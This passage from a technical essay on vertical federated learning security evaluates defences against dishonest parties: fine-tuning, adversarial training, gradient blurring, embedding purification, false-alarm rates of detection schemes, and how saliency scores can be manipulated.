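One way to fix the model is to continue training it on the inputs that a search or an attack has found, with the correct labels. Pang and colleagues tried this fine-tuning on the digit and small-photograph datasets, using inputs from their gradient-based attack. Afterwards, 64.2% of the dominating inputs for the digits and 94.0% of those for the photographs no longer reached the 95% threshold. Accuracy on ordinary data rose by 0.04% for the digits and fell by 0.62% for the photographs.

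These are good results, but they cover only the inputs used in the fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning can prevent attackers from finding new inputs. They hope to alternate between searching and fine-tuning until the search finds very little. But the search misses so much that this could happen well before the model is safe.

They also worry that fine-tuning makes the other parties stronger, and a small example shows why. Suppose ordinary records give the lender a sum a of +2 or −2 and the bank a sum b of +2 or −2, and either party can push its sum to 4 by altering its records. At a = 4, the lender gets an approval even when b = −2, with a score of 0.88. Now suppose fine-tuning doubles the bank's weights. Ordinary bank records then give +4 or −4, so a = 4 only produces a tie when b = −4. But the bank can now push its sum to 8, which would give a score of 0.998 against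 a lender record of −2, compared with 0.88 before.

Adversarial training, a more general method, trains a model on adversarial examples as well as ordinary data. Pang and colleagues used examples that each targeted a single joint input and then repeated their white-box attack with limited changes.

| Dataset | Success at 95%, before | Success at 95%, after | Success at 99%, before | Success at 99%, after |
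|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 42.8% | 34.9% | 22.0% | 16.4% |
| Credit | 87.6% | 96.0% | 52.6% | 40.8% |
| Vehicle | 87.9% | 89.6% | 74.8% | 87.7% |
| MNIST | 34.5% | 33.4% | 16.7% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 44.3% | 27.8% |

The training had its usual effect of raising accuracy on adversarial examples, from under 30% to between 64% and 90%. But it gave little protection against dominating inputs, and on the vehicle data the attack became more successful at both thresholds. The clearest benefit was on CIFAR-10 at the stricter threshold, where the attack's success rate fell by more than a third.

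None of these methods directly balances the parties' gradients. A designer could add a training penalty whenever one party's saliency score is much larger than the other's. In two-class HeteroLR, this would even out the parties' absolute weights, but a lender could still dominate by sending larger values. Limiting the sum that each party can contribute would be more reliable. If the bank's fraud records give b = −10 and the coordinator accepts no a above 5, the lender cannot get an approval for those customers. However, the model would also ignore part of the evidence about customers whose honest records give an a above 5.

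### Making the server model harder to copy

In the two later attacks, PGAC and SGAC, the attacker trains its imitation of the server model partly on the gradients it receives during joint training. The server could blur those gradients or withhold some of them.

Liu and Jiang tested three such countermeasures against PGAC. Adding a little random noise to the gradients had almost no effect, but enough noise to flip their signs could stop the attack. Sending only the largest gradient entries did not help much, probably because these include the ones that reveal the labels. The third method adds noise to randomly chosen entries and keeps those that still exceed a threshold. It worked when the server kept a quarter of the entries or fewer, but accuracy then dropped to 61.38%, compared with about 92% in their other tests on the same images.

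Liu and colleagues found much the same for SGAC, where noise worked only if it was strong. Keeping at most 30% of the noisy entries also worked, but accuracy fell to 60.47%, from about 85% in other tests. They also trained the server model on simulated attacks, which reduced the success rate by up to 24.35% for a version of the attack used in training, but a version not used in training still succeeded more than 81% of the time. This training also lowered accuracy on ordinary data by 18.65% on average.

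A lender is unlikely to accept losses of this size to prevent an attack that may never happen. Blurred gradients would also do nothing against the original attack, which learns from the finished model's predictions. That attack needs altered customer records in the bank's database, and Pang and colleagues accept that a bank might notice these if it examined its customers' data closely. The bank could start with a simple check for near-identical accounts.

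### Checking and repairing embeddings

Once the model is in use, the server could look for unusual embeddings. Dominating inputs are hard to recognize in their raw form. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell them from ordinary inputs, and it scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The outputs of the attacker's local model were more informative. The researchers took equal numbers of outputs from dominating and ordinary inputs and sorted them into five clusters by similarity. They marked a cluster as suspicious if most of its outputs came from dominating inputs, and as normal if most came from ordinary ones. At the 95% threshold, this detector was right 85% of the time on the vehicle data and 72% on the credit data, but only 64% on the digits and 60% on the small photographs. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was higher at the 99% threshold, where attacks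 usually need larger changes.

For the small photographs, the F1 score, which falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms, was only 33%. With an accuracy of 60%, such a low score means that the detector missed most of the attacks. The method also requires labelled examples of both kinds and access to the suspect's embeddings, and a bank has neither if the lender runs the server.

#### Purification

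Some defences try to correct an embedding instead of rejecting it. *RVFR*, by Liu, Xie and colleagues, tries to recover the "feature subspace", the pattern that honest features normally follow, to protect against both backdoors planted in training and attacks on the finished model. *VFLIP* (2024) identifies backdoored embeddings and then purifies them.

Suppose a lender, a bank and a phone company each send a server one number per customer, and the three numbers are normally almost equal. If they send 6, 1 and 1, the server can treat the 6 as probably wrong and replace it with 1. If there are only a lender and a bank, and they send 6 and 1, the server can detect that something is wrong but not which number to correct.

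Purification therefore relies on overlap between the parties' data, which may be scarce in the systems that most need protection. A lender pays a bank mainly for information that it cannot get elsewhere. If only the bank knows about a fraud involving a customer, its embedding for that customer may look inconsistent with the other parties' embeddings, and a purifier could remove the warning. Purification is also difficult for graph data because the embeddings of linked nodes depend on one another, which makes normal patterns hard to learn. Yang and colleagues note in *RDC-GVFL* that neither RVFR nor CoPur, a related method, can be applied directly when each party holds part of a graph.

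Honest parties may also have reasons to send distorted embeddings. *HFIA* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a party add gradient-based noise to its embeddings to stop the server's owner from inferring its private features. The noise reduced performance on the joint task by less than 5%. But a detector would have to distinguish this protective noise from an attack, and a purifier might remove the noise.

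There are still few defences against backdoors. Hu, Chen and Wang, in *FILTER* (2026), attribute the difficulty of developing them to the split design, in which the central server does not control the whole model.

### Ordinary inputs that set off an alarm

A more direct alarm would measure the dominated proportion. For each query, the coordinator would combine the lender's input with many stored bank records and raise an alarm if at least 95% of the combinations gave the same label. But honest inputs can dominate too. Pang and colleagues found that 25.0% of ordinary inputs reached this threshold on the credit data, 2.63% on the small photographs, 0.87% on the digits, 0.86% on the vehicle data and none on the tagged photographs.

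A plausible reason for the high credit figure is that, by the researchers' count, only 5,000 of the 30,000 customers belong to the class the model is meant to catch. For many of the others, one party's records may be enough to rule out that class.

Whether such an alarm is useful depends on how common attacks are. As an illustration, the table gives the expected results for 10,000 queries, assuming that one in 100 is an attack. It uses the white-box success rates with limited changes as detection rates, since an attack that falls short of the threshold raises no alarm.

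| Dataset | Attacks detected (of 100) | False alarms (from 9,900 honest queries) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 88 | 2,475 | 3% |
| MNIST | 35 | 86 | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99 | 260 | 28% |
| Vehicle | 88 | 85 | 51% |

On the credit data, an investigator would look into about 29 alarms for each real attack. If only one query in 1,000 were an attack, the share of alarms caused by real attacks would fall to about 0.3% for the credit data and 4% for the digits.

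A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. At 99%, only 2.1% of ordinary credit inputs dominate, so about 20% of the alarms would be real. However, the alarm would detect only 53% of attacks instead of 88%. The missed attacks may do harm, because an input below the threshold can still control most of the other party's records.

Counting alarms over time works better against an attacker who cheats often. With 1,000 honest credit queries a day, the coordinator would expect about 250 alarms, give or take 14. If 100 of the 1,000 queries were attacks, the expected number would rise to about 313, which would stand out. If only ten were attacks, it would rise to 256, which is within normal daily variation.

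The false-alarm rate also depends on how the parties divide the data. It would be about 50% for a party with 18 of the 28 columns of each digit image. When three or five parties had more even shares, none of the attacker's ordinary inputs dominated on either the digits or the small photographs.

### Where a saliency alarm fails

Pang and colleagues suggest using the other party's saliency map to filter out these false alarms. If an ordinary input appears to dominate, the map would show whether the bank's contribution is really negligible. This cannot work in two-class HeteroLR, the model they used for the credit data, because the bank's saliency score in that model is a fixed number times s(1 − s), so it depends only on how confident the joint prediction is.

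The table uses the earlier example, in which the bank's absolute weights add up to 1.3 and its ordinary records give +2 or −2 equally often.

| Lender's a | Bank's b | Joint score | Bank's saliency score | Bank records that lead to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.136 | 50% |
| 2.1 | −2 | 0.52 | 0.324 | 100% |
| 1 | +2 | 0.95 | 0.059 | 50% |
| 5 | −2 | 0.95 | 0.059 | 100% |

In the first two rows, a lender turns a refusal into an approval by changing a from 0 to 2.1. The bank's records no longer affect any decision, yet the bank's saliency score more than doubles because the prediction has moved close to the cut-off. An alarm triggered by a falling score would miss exactly the customers whose outcome the attack has changed.

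The last two rows have the same saliency score. In the third, both parties have favourable records, and a bad bank record would have led to a refusal. In the fourth, the lender overrides the bank completely. Replacing the bank's record separates the two cases, which no threshold on the saliency score can do.

A split network might do better, since the bank's score there depends on more than the final probability. To find out, researchers would have to compare scores under attack with scores for equally confident honest predictions. Comparing average scores would not be enough, because attacks tend to produce confident predictions.

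### Scores that someone has manipulated

Even if no party misreports its score or distorts the gradients it sends, the model itself may give misleading gradients. Suppose a lender that runs the server model builds it so that

score = sigmoid(a) + 0.001 · sin(1000 · b)

The bank's data can move this score by at most 0.001 in either direction, so they almost never matter. But the derivative with respect to b is cos(1000 · b), whose absolute value averages about 0.64. That is more than twice the highest derivative possible in ordinary HeteroLR, so a saliency alarm would flag the bank as influential.

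An auditor can detect the trick by estimating the derivative with a larger step. Changing b by 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.002, so the estimate is at most 0.02. Averaging the derivative over nearby values of b also works, as long as the auditor averages before taking absolute values, so that the positive and negative slopes cancel.

Image researchers have manipulated the saliency maps of trained networks in similar ways. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, continued training image classifiers with a penalty based on the classifiers' saliency maps. This made the maps misleading and reduced accuracy only slightly. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, altered the image rather than the model. Barely visible changes produced a map of their choice with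 almost no effect on the output. They traced the problem to sharp bends in the network's output and found that smoother activation functions made the maps harder to manipulate.

A dishonest lender could try the second method with its own input, searching for one that keeps the label it wants while raising the bank's saliency score to avoid an alarm. This reverses the usual penalty in the attack. In two-class HeteroLR, the lender can raise the score only by moving the prediction closer to the cut-off, but a split network gives it other ways to do so.

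A later reply, *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020), explains why manipulation is so easy. Gradients also measure how the output responds to input changes that never occur in real data, and a model's owner can alter that response without affecting predictions on realistic data. The paper proposes keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which real data vary.

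The earlier example of shared income shows how this would work for parties. The bank's saliency score was 0, 0.125 or 0.75 in three models that treated every real customer identically. In real data, the two parties' copies of the income always change together. If an auditor keeps only the part of the gradient in the direction of that joint change, the bank scores 0.125 in all three models. But to find the direction, someone has to study the lender's and the bank's records together, which vertical federated learning is designed to avoid.

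### Choosing between a saliency alarm and a replacement test

A replacement test needs more computation than a saliency score but less cooperation from the bank. Once the bank has stored the embeddings of 299 customers with the coordinator, the coordinator can run the test without further help. If a saliency score is measured at the bank's own features, the bank has to finish the calculation for every query.

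| | Saliency alarm | Replacement test |
|---|---|---|
| Work per query | One backward pass and a report from the bank | 59 to 299 runs of the server model |
| Data shared | One number about the current customer's bank record | Stored embeddings of many customers |
| Main false alarms | Honest, confident predictions | Honest inputs that dominate |
| Main blind spots | Attacks near the cut-off, manipulated gradients | Bank records unlike any in the sample |

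In two-class HeteroLR, the extra computation is trivial. The coordinator can sort the bank's stored sums, and for any a, the share of sums above −a is the share of records that lead to approval. For a large server model, the coordinator could test a random 5% of queries. If a lender made 100 attacks, the chance that none would be tested is less than 1%, although the test would still have to distinguish those attacks from honest inputs.

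If the lender sees the test's results, it could work out the whole distribution of the bank's sums by sending different values of a and noting the share of approvals each time. It would learn nothing about a particular customer, but the bank may regard the distribution as a trade secret. The coordinator should therefore report alarms only to the bank or an independent auditor.

As with pictures and questions, random replacement can pair records that would never occur together. Drawing the replacements from customers with similar lender records would avoid this. But if the lender has falsified its record, the replacements would come from customers who resemble the false record, and their bank records may well support the approval the lender wants. Drawing from all customers is safer against an attacker but gives less realistic pairings when the lender is honest, so an auditor may want to run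 both versions.

Neither method proves dishonesty. A lender's honest record may be so favourable that the bank's data cannot change the result. Only checking the record against its source, such as a payslip or a payment history, can show whether it is true. This check can also reveal an attack aimed at one customer. If the lender knows that b = −2 for that customer, it can raise a just enough to secure the approval. When enough other customers have a lower b, the dominated proportion stays below 95%, and the bank's saliency score is close to its maximum.
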